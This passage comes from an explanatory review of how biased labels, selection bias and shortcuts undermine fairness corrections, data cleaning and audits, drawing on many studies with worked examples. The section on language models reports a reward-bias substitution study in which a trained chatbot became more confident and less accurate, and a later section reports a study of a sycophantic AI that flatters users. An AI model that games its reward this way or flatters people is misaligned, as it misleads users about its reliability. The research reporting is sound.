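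| Predictions only | 44% | 2% | 4% |
| Doubly robust method | 100% | 93% | 86% |

The weights were meant to correct for both dropout and the mismatch between raters and users, but using them alone could produce a larger error than making no correction. On PRISM, where ratings ran from 1 to 100, the unweighted average was off by 1.3 points and the weighted average by 25.5. Guerdan and colleagues note that weighting becomes unstable when some kinds of cases have little chance of appearing in the sample.

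In the synthetic data, some of the simpler methods improved as more raters dropped out. The dropouts happened to bring the average of the remaining ratings closer to the average in the target population, so one sampling error partly cancelled the other.

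## Do fairness corrections fail when the labels are biased?

Fairness corrections are meant to make a model treat groups of people equally. Developers usually use the recorded labels to measure how unequally the model treats them. If label errors are more common in one group, developers may correct for a gap that is the wrong size, or even in the opposite direction from the real one.

### Measuring fairness with recorded labels

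Group fairness measures compare a model's decisions between groups, such as women and men. The table gives the common criteria for a model that decides who gets a loan.

| Criterion | What must be equal between groups | Needs labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The selection rate: the share of all applicants who are accepted | No |
| Equal opportunity | The true positive rate: the share accepted among those who would repay | Yes |
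| False positive parity | The false positive rate: the share accepted among those who would default | Yes |
| Equalized odds | Both the true positive rate and the false positive rate | Yes |

A developer can enforce a criterion by altering the training data, adding a constraint during training or setting a separate threshold for each group. Three of the four criteria require knowing who would repay, and the recorded labels are normally the only source of that information.

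Wrong labels distort some of these measures and not others. Suppose that, of 200 women, 100 would repay a loan and 100 would default, and that a model accepts 80 of the good payers and 20 of the defaulters. Past loan officers recorded half of the good payers, chosen at random, as defaulters. The model accepts about 40 of the 50 good payers with correct labels, so the measured true positive rate is still about 80%. But the 150 recorded defaulters include the other 50 good payers, and the model accepts about 40 of them. It therefore accepts about 60 of the 150, and the false positive rate appears to be about 40% when it is really 20%.

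*Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (Liao and Naghizadeh, 2022) proves a general version of this. If past decision-makers recorded qualified people in the disadvantaged group as unqualified, a model that satisfies demographic parity or equal opportunity on the biased data also satisfies that criterion on the true outcomes, but false positive parity fails. If they recorded unqualified people in the advantaged group as qualified, equal opportunity is the criterion that generally fails, and demographic parity still holds.

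A model can meet a fairness criterion and still be inaccurate. In a test on credit scores, Liao and Naghizadeh lowered the recorded repayment rates of Black borrowers. Under demographic parity and equal opportunity, the thresholds rose for both Black and white borrowers, so the lender turned away more people from both groups who would have repaid. Without a fairness constraint, however, the lender would have excluded all Black borrowers, even at fairly low levels of bias.

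These results assume that label errors are random within each group. In the earlier heart-attack example they were not, and the miss rate was higher for women even though the true positive rates calculated from the records were equal.

### When more data made the gap wider

A popular remedy for unfairness is to collect more data, especially about groups that the model serves badly. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, tested what happens when the new labels are biased too. They compared five strategies for choosing which cases to label next:

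- Random sampling takes any case.
- Uncertainty sampling takes the case the model is least sure about.
- Adaptive sampling takes extra cases from the group for which the model currently performs worse.
- Adaptive sampling with uncertainty takes the least certain cases from that group.
- Fair active learning looks for cases that should reduce both the model's uncertainty and the gap between groups.

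The last three are meant to improve fairness, and all three use the recorded labels to decide which group needs help.

One dataset, Adult, comes from the 1994 US census and records whether a person earned more than $50,000. About a third of the men did, but only a tenth of the women. Li and colleagues treated income as a biased proxy for something like economic contribution. To simulate the true label, they changed the labels of randomly chosen women from negative to positive until the same proportion of women as men had positive labels. Each strategy started with 10 labelled people and added one at a time, up to 200.

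The other dataset had 1,471 tweets, which 170 crowd workers had labelled as offensive or not. Annotators are more likely to label a harmless tweet as offensive if it is in African American English. Each tweet had about ten labels, and the researchers used the one from the worker whose accuracy differed most between African American English and other tweets. For the true label, they used an earlier set of majority votes by workers who were told to consider context rather than particular words.

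They trained every model on the recorded labels and tested it on both kinds. The table shows two of the starkest results.

| Data and strategy | Judged on recorded labels | Judged on true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Income, fair active learning | More accurate for women, and the gap shrinks | Less accurate for women, and the gap grows |
| Tweets, uncertainty sampling | More accurate for African American English, and the gap shrinks | Less accurate for African American English, and the gap grows |

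The other strategies produced similar patterns. Someone who relied on the recorded labels would have concluded that the disadvantaged groups were men and people who don't write in African American English. They would also have chosen uncertainty sampling, which looked like the fairest of the five strategies on both datasets but was actually the least fair.

The approximate income rates help explain this. According to the records, a model that predicts a low income for everybody is right about 90% of women and 67% of men, so women seem to be the better-served group. As the model gets more data, it comes closer to reproducing the recorded labels. If it reproduced them perfectly, it would show no gap on the records, but on the true labels it would be right about every man and wrong about 23% of women. That 23% is the difference between women's true high-income rate of a third and their recorded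 rate of a tenth.

The label errors in both datasets were severe. In the income data, about 70% of the women whose true label was positive were recorded as negative. The tweet labels came from real people, but the researchers chose the worst case. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns may differ elsewhere. Random sampling showed a similar pattern, so the fairness strategies probably didn't cause the growing gap, but they failed to prevent it.

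Two later papers found similar problems with recorded labels. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) used a dataset from Lenders and Calders, who had primed people to be biased against male students and then asked them to predict whether students would pass an exam. The real exam results were also available. Existing fairness methods looked better than they were when the researchers tested them on the biased predictions. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports a test of models that mark out regions of face images from the CelebA dataset. When the researchers raised label bias from 50% to 75%, the measured gap between groups fell from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the true gap rose from 5.5% to 17.0%.

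Collecting more data mainly helps when groups are too small in the training set. In the experiments of *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), label bias affected fairness considerably more than underrepresentation did.

### When a fairness constraint undoes label bias

Blum and Stangl (2019) reached a more encouraging result in *Recovering from Biased Data*. They proved that, under certain conditions, training on biased data with an equal opportunity constraint produces the model that most accurately predicts the true outcomes.

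Suppose a college has records of 600 applicants from group A and 300 from group B. Half of each group have strong applications, and 80% of those applicants would do well at the college, compared with 20% of the rest, so the best rule is to accept the strong applicants. But past assessors wrongly recorded as unpromising half of the group B applicants who would do well. Of the 150 strong applicants in group B, 120 would do well, but the records show only 60 as promising and 90 as unpromising. A model that minimises errors on these records will reject all 150, because rejecting them makes 60 errors and accepting them makes 90.

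Equal opportunity prevents this. If the model rejects everyone in group B, the group's true positive rate is zero, so the model must reject everyone in group A too. That would avoid 30 apparent errors in group B but add 180 in group A. The model does better by accepting strong applicants from both groups. This is the right rule, and it also satisfies the constraint on the biased records because the assessors' errors were random.

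If group B is at most a third of the population and the best rule is wrong about fewer than a quarter of people, the proof holds for any amount of this label bias, unless every promising applicant in group B is mislabelled. It also holds when some of group B's applicants are missing from the data, as long as whether an applicant is missing depends only on whether they would do well.

However, the proof assumes that the best rule accepts the same share of each group and is equally accurate for both. Blum and Stangl acknowledge that equal rates may be unrealistic in some settings. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extended the result to other kinds of data and models, but the most accurate model must still be fair on the true outcomes.

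Blum and Stangl also studied reweighting, which gives recorded positives in group B more weight until they make up the same share as in group A. It can correct for label bias (mislabelled positives) or selection bias (missing positives) alone, but it can fail when the data have both. Suppose a quarter of each group is qualified and group B has 240 people.

| People in group B | True number | In the data | Recorded as qualified |
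|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Unqualified | 180 | 60 | 0 |

Half of the qualified people in group B have the wrong label, and two-thirds of the unqualified people are missing. Of the 120 people in the data, 30 are therefore labelled qualified, which is a quarter, as in group A. The two errors cancel out in the overall rate, so reweighting changes nothing and the wrong labels remain. A model makes 30 errors against the recorded labels whether it accepts all the qualified people and no one else or rejects everyone in group B. If the assessors had mislabelled 36 qualified people instead of 30, rejecting everyone would look better even after reweighting.

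This is clear theoretical support for the claim that threats interact. A developer who tested reweighting on each bias separately would have missed the failure.

### Matching the correction to the bias

A developer who knows that the data are biased still has to choose a fairness criterion. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) analyses this choice by imagining a "fair world" in which some criterion holds. The developer sees only a distorted version of this world, and a good correction recovers the model that would be accurate there.

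They considered two ideas of fairness. Statistical parity means that the outcome is equally common in every group. "We're All Equal" means that people with the same recorded features have the same chance of the outcome, whatever their group. They combined each idea with label bias and with selection bias, and assumed that both biases depend only on a person's group and true outcome.

| Fair world | Label bias | Selection bias |
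|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Enforcing equal selection rates can recover the fair model | Enforcing equal selection rates can overshoot |
| We're All Equal | Leaving group membership out of the model may help | Leaving group membership out of the model may help |

Under statistical parity, label bias is the easier problem because it changes people's labels but not their features. The fair model therefore has the same selection rates on the biased data as in the fair world. This reasoning and Liao and Naghizadeh's proof both suggest that statistical parity can work when label bias is the only problem, although Blum and Stangl list it as inadequate for label bias.

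Selection bias changes the mix of features in the data. Suppose half of all women and half of all men would succeed in a job. Of 1,000 women, 500 have a relevant degree, and 80% of those would succeed, compared with 20% of the others. The employer's data include all the men but omit half of the women who would succeed, which leaves 300 women with a degree and 450 without. A model that gives every woman the right probability will have an average prediction of 44% for the women in the data and 50% for the men.

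To equalize the averages, a developer might add six percentage points to every woman's prediction. When the employer then uses the corrected model on all applicants, women will average 56% and men 50%, a gap that the original model did not have.

Favier and colleagues used their theory to explain earlier simulations by Wick and colleagues, in which most of the fairness methods did well under label bias but overshot under selection bias. In their own simulations, a method that minimises the gap during training performed best overall under label bias but poorly under selection bias. Reweighting did worse than the theory predicted on selection bias, the problem it is supposed to fix.

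For "We're All Equal", the theory implies patterns that a developer can check for in the data. If label bias is the cause, plotting one group's recorded probabilities against the other's should give a straight line. If selection bias is the cause, the odds should be proportional. These patterns can help rule out an explanation, but several fair worlds may fit the same data, so a developer needs outside knowledge to choose between them. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) makes the similar point that labels that measure an outcome badly can look much like labels that accurately record the effects of past injustice, but require quite different corrections.

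### Equal in the data, unequal in the city

Selection bias can also make a correction too weak. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Suppose good payers in both groups have credit scores spread evenly from 50 to 100, and the bank lent to all of them in group A but only to those who scored at least 70 in group B. A developer who wants the model to accept 90% of the good payers in each group's data will set a threshold of 55 for group A and 73 for group B. Among all applicants, the model will accept 90% of group A's good payers but only 54% of group B's.

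In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) call the unfairness that remains after such a correction "residual unfairness". They prove that, under conditions like the bank's, it disadvantages the same group that the earlier decisions did.

They also studied New York's stop-and-frisk programme, in which police stopped and searched people on the street. They trained a model to predict which people suspected of carrying a weapon had one, then set thresholds so that, in the police data, it would wrongly target the same share of innocent people in every group. They then estimated those shares for the whole city.

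| Group | Innocent people targeted, police data | Innocent people targeted, city population |
|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% |
| Black | 11% | 14% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% |
| Other | 11% | 16% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% |

Kallus and Zhou estimated the city figures by weighting the stops to match the population by race and police precinct. They assumed that, within each race and precinct, the people police stopped were otherwise like everyone else. That is doubtful, because police are supposed to stop people who seem suspicious. The direction of the gap is therefore more credible than its exact size. Their table also doesn't include an uncorrected model, so it shows that the correction was insufficient but not that it did harm.

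A developer who knows the features of the whole population can use the same weights to estimate each group's true positive rate in that population and set the thresholds accordingly. This works only if the recorded features account for who got into the data, and it does not correct wrong labels.

The problem can get worse if a model keeps learning from its own decisions. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that a system trained to reduce the gap among accepted people can learn decisions that conceal the gap in the whole population. It considers predicting the missing outcomes of rejected people and analyses how errors in those predictions distort the fairness measure.

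### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

Giving a model every available feature can backfire when the label is a proxy, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) showed in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. A feature may improve predictions of the proxy while making predictions of the target worse. Developers often include every feature on the theory that training will give the useless ones little weight.

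Suppose two people each have three past arrests. Police make an arrest for one in five offences where the first person lives, and for one in ten where the second lives. The first has probably committed about 15 offences and the second about 30. Suppose also that people in both areas commit 20 offences on average, and that each person's future offending is halfway between their past level and that average.

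| Neighbourhood | Past arrests | Past offences | Future offences | Future arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily policed | 3 | 15 | 17.5 | 3.5 |
| Lightly policed | 3 | 30 | 25 | 2.5 |

A model that predicts arrests and uses neighbourhood as an input will correctly give the first person the higher score, but that ranking is backwards as a prediction of crime. A model that uses only past arrests would give both people the same score, which is closer to the truth.

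Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derived the rule that a feature should be left out if, among people who are alike in the model's other features, it is linked to the proxy in one direction and to the target in the other. The link to the proxy is visible in the data, but the link to the target usually isn't. If the proxy differs from the target only by independent random noise, extra features generally help.

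Researchers tested whether leaving out the neighbourhood improved predictions of reoffending, using 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county. Nobody knows who really reoffended, so they simulated that outcome under different assumptions. Leaving out the neighbourhood helped if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age with the same number of past arrests, but made predictions worse if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The data could not show which assumption was right.

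Their other test used the public dataset from the US health-care audit. They trained two models to predict patients' future costs, one with 150 features and one with 128, which left out past costs and demographic features such as race, sex and age. They then checked which patients went on to have at least three chronic conditions. The 128-feature model found more of these patients, and selected more Black patients, for every size of care programme they tested. Removing features thus reduced the effect of a biased label without replacing it, although the check still relied on diagnosed conditions.

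### Combining fairness corrections

A developer could try several corrections together if single ones are too narrow. *FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) presents a toolkit for testing such combinations. Of its twelve fairness methods, three change the training data, five change how the model learns and four adjust the model's predictions afterwards. The researchers tested methods singly and in combination on seven types of model.

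They first used synthetic datasets, most of which had one fault that one of the methods was designed to fix. They then predicted strokes over two years in 11,160 real patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and measured the gaps between groups defined by race and sex. Gaps range from 0 to 1, and a negative change in the table is an improvement.

| Result | Single methods | Combinations |
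|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data: average change in equalized odds gap | −0.018 | −0.033 |
| Synthetic data: average change in demographic parity gap | −0.015 | −0.029 |
| Stroke data: runs that reduced the equalized odds gap | 22.3% | 26.2% |
| Stroke data: runs that reduced the demographic parity gap | 27.4% | 26.2% |
| Stroke data: average change in equalized odds gap | +0.072 | +0.163 |
| Stroke data: average change in demographic parity gap | +0.061 | +0.159 |

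Combinations did better than single methods on the synthetic data but lost somewhat more accuracy. On the stroke data, roughly three-quarters of all runs failed to reduce the equalized odds gap, and a similar share failed to reduce the demographic parity gap. Combinations reduced the equalized odds gap slightly more often than single methods did and the demographic parity gap slightly less often. On average, they widened both gaps by more than twice as much as single methods did.

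Souligne and colleagues emphasise the best combinations. One reduced the equalized odds gap of a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, from 0.063 to 0.014 with almost no loss of accuracy. But they chose it after comparing many runs, so part of its advantage may be luck. The averages are a better guide to what a developer should expect from a combination chosen without testing.

The study provides little evidence about label bias. One synthetic dataset had wrong labels for cases near the boundary between positive and negative, but the published averages combine it with datasets that had other faults. In the stroke data, the researchers measured the equalized odds gap against recorded strokes. If doctors missed more strokes in one group, a method could have appeared to narrow this gap while widening the true one, or appeared to fail when it had helped.

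## Does cleaning data or removing a shortcut create other errors?

A developer can try to repair faulty data before training, instead of adjusting the model to allow for the faults. Software often does this automatically by filling in missing values, replacing extreme ones and changing labels that look wrong. In *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues (2023) evaluated 26,400 models to see how such repairs affect accuracy and fairness.

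### Automatic repairs to five datasets

The researchers used five public datasets: two of census records, two about credit and one of patients who may have heart disease. They tested three kinds of repair separately:

- They filled in missing values with the column's average, its most common value or a placeholder meaning "missing".
- They looked for outliers, such as values more than three standard deviations from the average, and replaced them with the column's average or most common value.
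- They used a program called cleanlab to find labels that were probably wrong, and flipped them.

For each combination of dataset, repair and type of model, they compared 100 pairs of results, one with the repair and one without. They used two fairness measures: equal opportunity and predictive parity, which requires positive predictions to be correct equally often in both groups. The groups differed by sex, race or age. The table shows the number of comparisons in which fairness or accuracy changed significantly.

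| Repair | Fairness worse | Fairness unchanged | Fairness better | Accuracy worse | Accuracy unchanged | Accuracy better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 51 | 128 | 37 | 28 | 82 | 106 |
| Outliers | 74 | 273 | 31 | 84 | 188 | 106 |
| Suspected label errors | 14 | 18 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 38 |
| Total | 139 | 419 | 78 | 112 | 274 | 250 |

Fairness did not change significantly in two-thirds of the 636 comparisons. When it did, it worsened almost twice as often as it improved. Accuracy changed significantly in 57% of comparisons, usually for the better, although the paper's abstract describes the effect on accuracy as insignificant in most cases.

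Equal opportunity, one of the two fairness measures, worsened in 32.7% of comparisons and improved in 7.5%. The other, predictive parity, improved somewhat more often than it worsened.

Cleaning data can do harm when it replaces real information with a guess. In one of the census datasets, occupation is blank for everyone under 18. Filling the blanks with the most common occupation records a 16-year-old as having that job, whereas a placeholder lets the model use the fact that the entry was blank. For categorical columns like this one, placeholders improved fairness more often than filling in the most common value did. Outliers can also be genuine, and if a heart patient has extremely high blood pressure, replacing the reading with the average makes the patient look healthier. If such readings are more common among sick patients in one group, the model will miss more of that group's illness.

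Developers can usually avoid this harm by comparing several repairs. Guha and colleagues looked at 40 combinations of dataset, group, error type and fairness measure. In 38 of them, at least one repair did not make fairness worse, but only 15 had a repair that improved both fairness and accuracy.

### Different results a year later

Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues (2024) published an extended version under the same title. It added demographic parity as a third fairness measure and compared groups defined by two characteristics, such as white men and Black women.

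Some results changed considerably. Repairing outliers now lowered accuracy in nearly half of the cases, up from 22%. It worsened equal opportunity in 48.7% of cases and improved it in 3.7%. Flipping suspicious labels improved equal opportunity in 81% of cases but worsened demographic parity in more than 75%, so whether this repair looks fair depends on the measure. When filling in missing values changed predictive parity, it usually improved it for groups defined by two characteristics, but the results were much more mixed for groups defined by one.

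While extending the study, the researchers found a bug in CleanML, the benchmark software they had built on. The bug sometimes matched results with the wrong repair. They fixed it, ran the whole study twice and got the same results. They do not say whether the bug affected the 2023 counts. They also changed some of the repairs and group definitions, so it is unclear why the 2023 and 2024 figures differ, but the 2024 figures are safer to use.

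Neither version can show whether the repairs made the data more accurate, because nobody had verified the original records. The researchers also repaired missing values and outliers in the test data, so part of any change in model accuracy may come from the altered test cases. They left the test labels as recorded, so the results would not reveal errors shared by the test and training labels.

Cleanlab may also miss errors of that kind. It flags labels that seem unlikely given the patterns in the data, and when doctors make the same error consistently, the wrong labels are part of those patterns.

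### Two shortcuts in one picture

Removing a shortcut can cause a different problem, because the model may have learned another shortcut. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) named this problem after the arcade game in which players hit one mole and another pops up.

The UrbanCars dataset contains pictures of cars pasted onto backgrounds, each with a second object added. The model has to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training pictures, the background and the object each match the car's type 95% of the time. A sedan usually appears in a setting like an alley, next to an object like a fire hydrant, and a truck might appear on a forest road with a cow. Only one training picture in 400 has both a mismatched background and a mismatched object.

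The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each method lost on mismatched pictures compared with the usual mix. A plus sign means accuracy rose.

| Training method | Accuracy on usual mix | Background mismatched | Object mismatched | Both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| CutMix | 96.6% | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |
| EIIL, one round | 95.5% | 4.2 | 24.7 | 44.9 |
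| EIIL, two rounds | 95.5% | 21.5 | 6.8 | 49.6 |
| Subsampling by background | 92.6% | +1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Subsampling by object | 93.1% | 60.2 | +2.5 | 62.4 |
| Subsampling by both | 71.1% | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Subsampling discards pictures until the chosen shortcut no longer predicts the type of car. Subsampling by background removed the loss from mismatched backgrounds but more than tripled the loss from mismatched objects. Subsampling by object nearly quadrupled the loss from mismatched backgrounds. Li and colleagues tested three other methods that also use shortcut labels. When given labels for only one shortcut, all four methods increased the model's reliance on the other.

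Subsampling by both cues nearly eliminated the losses, but accuracy on the usual mix fell to 71.1%, probably because balancing both cues leaves few pictures to train on.

CutMix, a general training technique that pastes a patch of one picture into another, does not target a particular shortcut. EIIL tries to infer the shortcut from a model that has had little training. After one round of training, the standard model's answers matched the background 83% of the time and the object 61% of the time. After two rounds, both figures were about 71%. EIIL therefore found mainly the background when it used the model from round one, and was better at finding the object when it used the model from round two. Each time, it made the other problem worse.

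Some of the increases in reliance were trivial. One method eliminated the loss from mismatched objects and raised the loss from mismatched backgrounds only from 15.3 to 16.0 points.

### Why the other shortcut takes over

One explanation is that training still favours easy cues. Once the background no longer predicts the type of car, the object still does so 95% of the time, and it may be easier to recognise than the car's shape. The object becomes more useful relative to the other cues, so the model is more likely to learn to depend on it.

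*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows that results can get worse even if the model gives the remaining shortcut no more weight than before. In the paper's simplified model, each cue adds its weight to a score if it points to the right answer and subtracts its weight if it points to the wrong one. The model is right if the score is above zero. Suppose the car's shape has a weight of 2, while the background and the object each have a weight of 3.

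| Picture | No correction | Background removed | Both shortcuts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both match | 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 |
| Background mismatched | 2 − 3 + 3 = 2 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 |
| Object mismatched | 2 + 3 − 3 = 2 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 |
| Both mismatched | 2 − 3 − 3 = −4 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 |

Removing the background shortcut makes a right answer wrong when only the object is mismatched, because the matching background had been cancelling out the misleading object. The skewed sample cancelled out the missed diagnoses in the hospital's forecast in much the same way.

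However, the lowest score in the table rises from −4 to −1 and then to 2. Alavi proves that, in this model, removing another shortcut never lowers accuracy in the worst-affected group. Removing every shortcut is also unnecessary if the genuine cue outweighs the ones that remain. If the car's shape had a weight of 4, removing the background would be enough, because 4 − 3 is above zero.

Alavi found the same pattern in bird photographs with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Training on randomly changed backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on photographs where only the watermark was misleading. But it raised accuracy in the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%, and removing both shortcuts raised that to 98.2%. In a harsher test, Alavi added eight shortcuts to pictures of cats and dogs. Removing four of them lowered accuracy by 42 percentage points on pictures where only the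 other four could mislead the model.

The photographs also provide evidence that shortcuts interact with label errors. Software meant to change only the background may also change the bird, which makes the original label wrong. Alavi introduced such mistakes deliberately. When the watermark shortcut remained and 5% of the edits were faulty, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. With both shortcuts removed, worst-group accuracy was still 85.9% when 10% of the edits were faulty.

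### Watermarks and a joint correction

UrbanCars is artificial, so Li and colleagues also studied ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They noticed that many of its training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. To test whether models use the watermark as a shortcut, they added a similar one to all the test pictures and called the result ImageNet-W. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points across the models they tested, and the models became more likely to classify any picture as a carton.

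They then tried to remove three shortcuts by altering the watermark, texture or background of training pictures. The table shows how much each model still relied on each shortcut, in percentage points (lower is better).

| Pictures altered in training | Accuracy lost to watermark | Accuracy gained on cartons with watermark | Accuracy lost to changed texture | Accuracy lost to changed background |
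|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| Watermark only | 5.8 | 14 | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| Texture only | 25.9 | 36 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| Background only | 25.0 | 36 | 68.4 | 4.7 |
| All, with Last Layer Ensemble | 6.2 | 10 | 61.0 | 3.8 |

Each single correction worsened at least one other figure, but the changes were far smaller than on UrbanCars. ImageNet has only 50 test pictures per category, so the increase from 30 to 36 points for cartons amounts to three pictures.

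Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains several versions of an image model's last layer, which turns the features found by earlier layers into an answer. It trains one version for each kind of alteration and one for unaltered pictures, all using the same features. A small classifier estimates which kind of alteration a new picture resembles and gives more weight to the matching layer's answer. The layers are separate because the alterations can interfere with one another. For example, changing a picture's texture can make a watermark stand out more.

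The method reduced reliance on every measured shortcut, on both datasets, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet, a single last layer trained on all the alterations did worse than the full method on most measures. But even with the full method, changing the texture lowered accuracy by 61 points. The developer also has to know which shortcuts to look for.

In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid that requirement. They found that adding a watermark shortcut to images that already had a background shortcut made a model depend less on the background. They warn that removing a weak shortcut could therefore make a model rely more on a strong one. Their method randomly masks parts of the model's attention, the weights that determine which parts of the input it uses most, so that the model cannot depend on one fixed region.

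### Language models

Models can also learn shortcuts from text. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, planted two cues in simple reasoning tasks and applied three standard corrections to the first cue only. In the hardest number task, the uncorrected model's answers agreed with the first cue 98% of the time and with the second 69% of the time. A model that ignored a cue would agree with it 50% of the time. After a correction that gave less weight to examples containing the first cue, agreement with that cue fell to 50%, while agreement with the second rose to 99.5%. The model had not learned the task, and without either cue it did no better than chance.

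Models shifted less to the second cue when the task was easy enough for them to learn, or when the correction only made them less confident on biased examples. In one task, adding label errors made most of the corrected models rely more on that cue, which is further evidence that label errors and shortcuts interact.

A newer example comes from training chatbots with a reward model, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Reward models often favour long answers, so developers may subtract points for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) used this penalty while training a small Llama model.

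| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens (pieces of words) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have missed the problem. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, which suggests the penalty was the cause. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the training pressure moved from length to confidence. Part of the effect may simply be that a model that has to be brief has less room to express doubt.

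They also retested a published correction for length bias on five reward models. When they pooled answers to different questions, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same question, the four most advanced models now favoured shorter ones, and in three of those four the correlation was stronger than before the correction. They also surveyed 30 papers on such corrections, and none reported enough evidence to rule out substitution.

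The same may happen with social biases. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) reports that, across ten language models, reducing one kind of bias, such as gender bias, often made others worse.

Experiments published in 2026 still found the effect in both vision and language models. But Lamparth and colleagues trained a model with only 3 billion parameters, and Alavi used vision models that were already several years old. None of these studies tested the leading models of 2026, so the size of the effect in those models is unknown.

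### Why cleaning did less harm

The cleaning studies found harm in a minority of cases, while correcting one shortcut on UrbanCars often increased reliance on the other. Much of this difference comes from the design of the experiments. Li and colleagues built two strong shortcuts into UrbanCars, so a model that lost one always had another available. Guha and colleagues used the errors already in their datasets, some of which may have been too small to matter. Their results are a better guide to how often routine cleaning has a measurable effect, although they cover only five datasets and rely on unverified labels. The small changes on ImageNet suggest that a typical shortcut correction does less damage than it did on UrbanCars.

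The two kinds of harm also need different remedies. Cleaning often does harm because the repair is wrong, as when software replaces a genuine blood pressure reading with an average. A developer can fix that with a better repair. Even a perfect correction for one shortcut can leave a model relying on another, so the developer also has to test the model on cases where each of the other known shortcuts gives the wrong answer.

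## Do partial corrections and audits give people false confidence?

Guerdan and colleagues warn about false confidence but did not measure anyone's trust in a model. The most direct evidence comes from experiments on labels and warnings.

### Experiments on labels and trust

*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a paper on labels for AI systems, summarises conflicting studies of whether labels make people trust a product more. One study found that trust labels increased users' trust in AI. Another team found that labels did not increase trust in online shops, but years later reported that labels were highly effective. The paper concludes that the effects are "not universal". One theory is that a label has most influence when a system seems moderately trustworthy, and less when people already trust or distrust it strongly.

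*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested the opposite case, in which people learn about a fault. The 2,610 participants interacted with a sycophantic AI system, one that tends to flatter users and agree with them. Some saw no label, some saw a notice that it was AI, and others saw one of two warnings about sycophancy. The plain notice made no detectable difference. Each warning lowered trust in the system's performance by 0.11 standard deviations, less than the 0.15 the researchers chose in advance as the smallest effect of interest. Moral trust fell slightly more, by 0.16 to 0.18. A fall of 0.18 would take an average person to about the 43rd percentile of the group that saw no label.

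The warnings had little effect on how much the system's advice swayed people. People's stated trust can therefore differ from how they act. If good news works the same way, a passed audit might improve a hospital's opinion of a model without changing how often its doctors follow the model.

Existing trust can also affect which faults people notice. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) compared models biased through a protected feature with models biased through a proxy for it. People who generally trusted AI noticed the direct bias as readily as others did, but were less likely to call a model unfair when the bias came through a proxy. They also tended to make more unfair decisions, although many of the effects were inconsistent. This matters for single corrections because deleting a feature such as sex from a model often leaves its proxies in place.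 But the study measured the trust people already had, so it does not show that a correction would increase trust.

People respond to information about fairness. *Disparate Impact Diminishes Consumer Trust Even for Advantaged Users* (2021) reports that unequal treatment lowers trust even among those who benefit from it. *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (2023) reports that visual design affects trust and perceived bias, so the same audit might reassure people more or less depending on how it is presented.

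None of these experiments measured whether a partial correction raises trust more than it improves the model. *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (2022), a literature review, records a concern that AI audits may promote unwarranted trust, but this is not a measured result. The other available evidence comes from how institutions use audits and what people claim about the results.

### The four-fifths rule

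Many audits of hiring tools use the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. If a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest rate for any group, the agencies generally treat the difference as evidence of "adverse impact".

Suppose that 4,000 men and 2,000 women apply for jobs, and a tool gives each of them a random score and accepts the top quarter. It will accept about 1,000 men and 500 women, or about 25% of each group. The ratio of the selection rates is therefore close to 1 and the tool passes, even though its scores contain no information about who could do the job.

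The same tool can fail the four-fifths rule when there are few applicants. If it chooses 5 people from 10 men and 10 women, it is certain to fail, because the most even split possible is 3 to 2. That gives selection rates of 30% and 20%, and 20% is only two-thirds of 30%, which is less than four-fifths. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, point out that the rule measures the size of a difference but not whether it could be due to chance.

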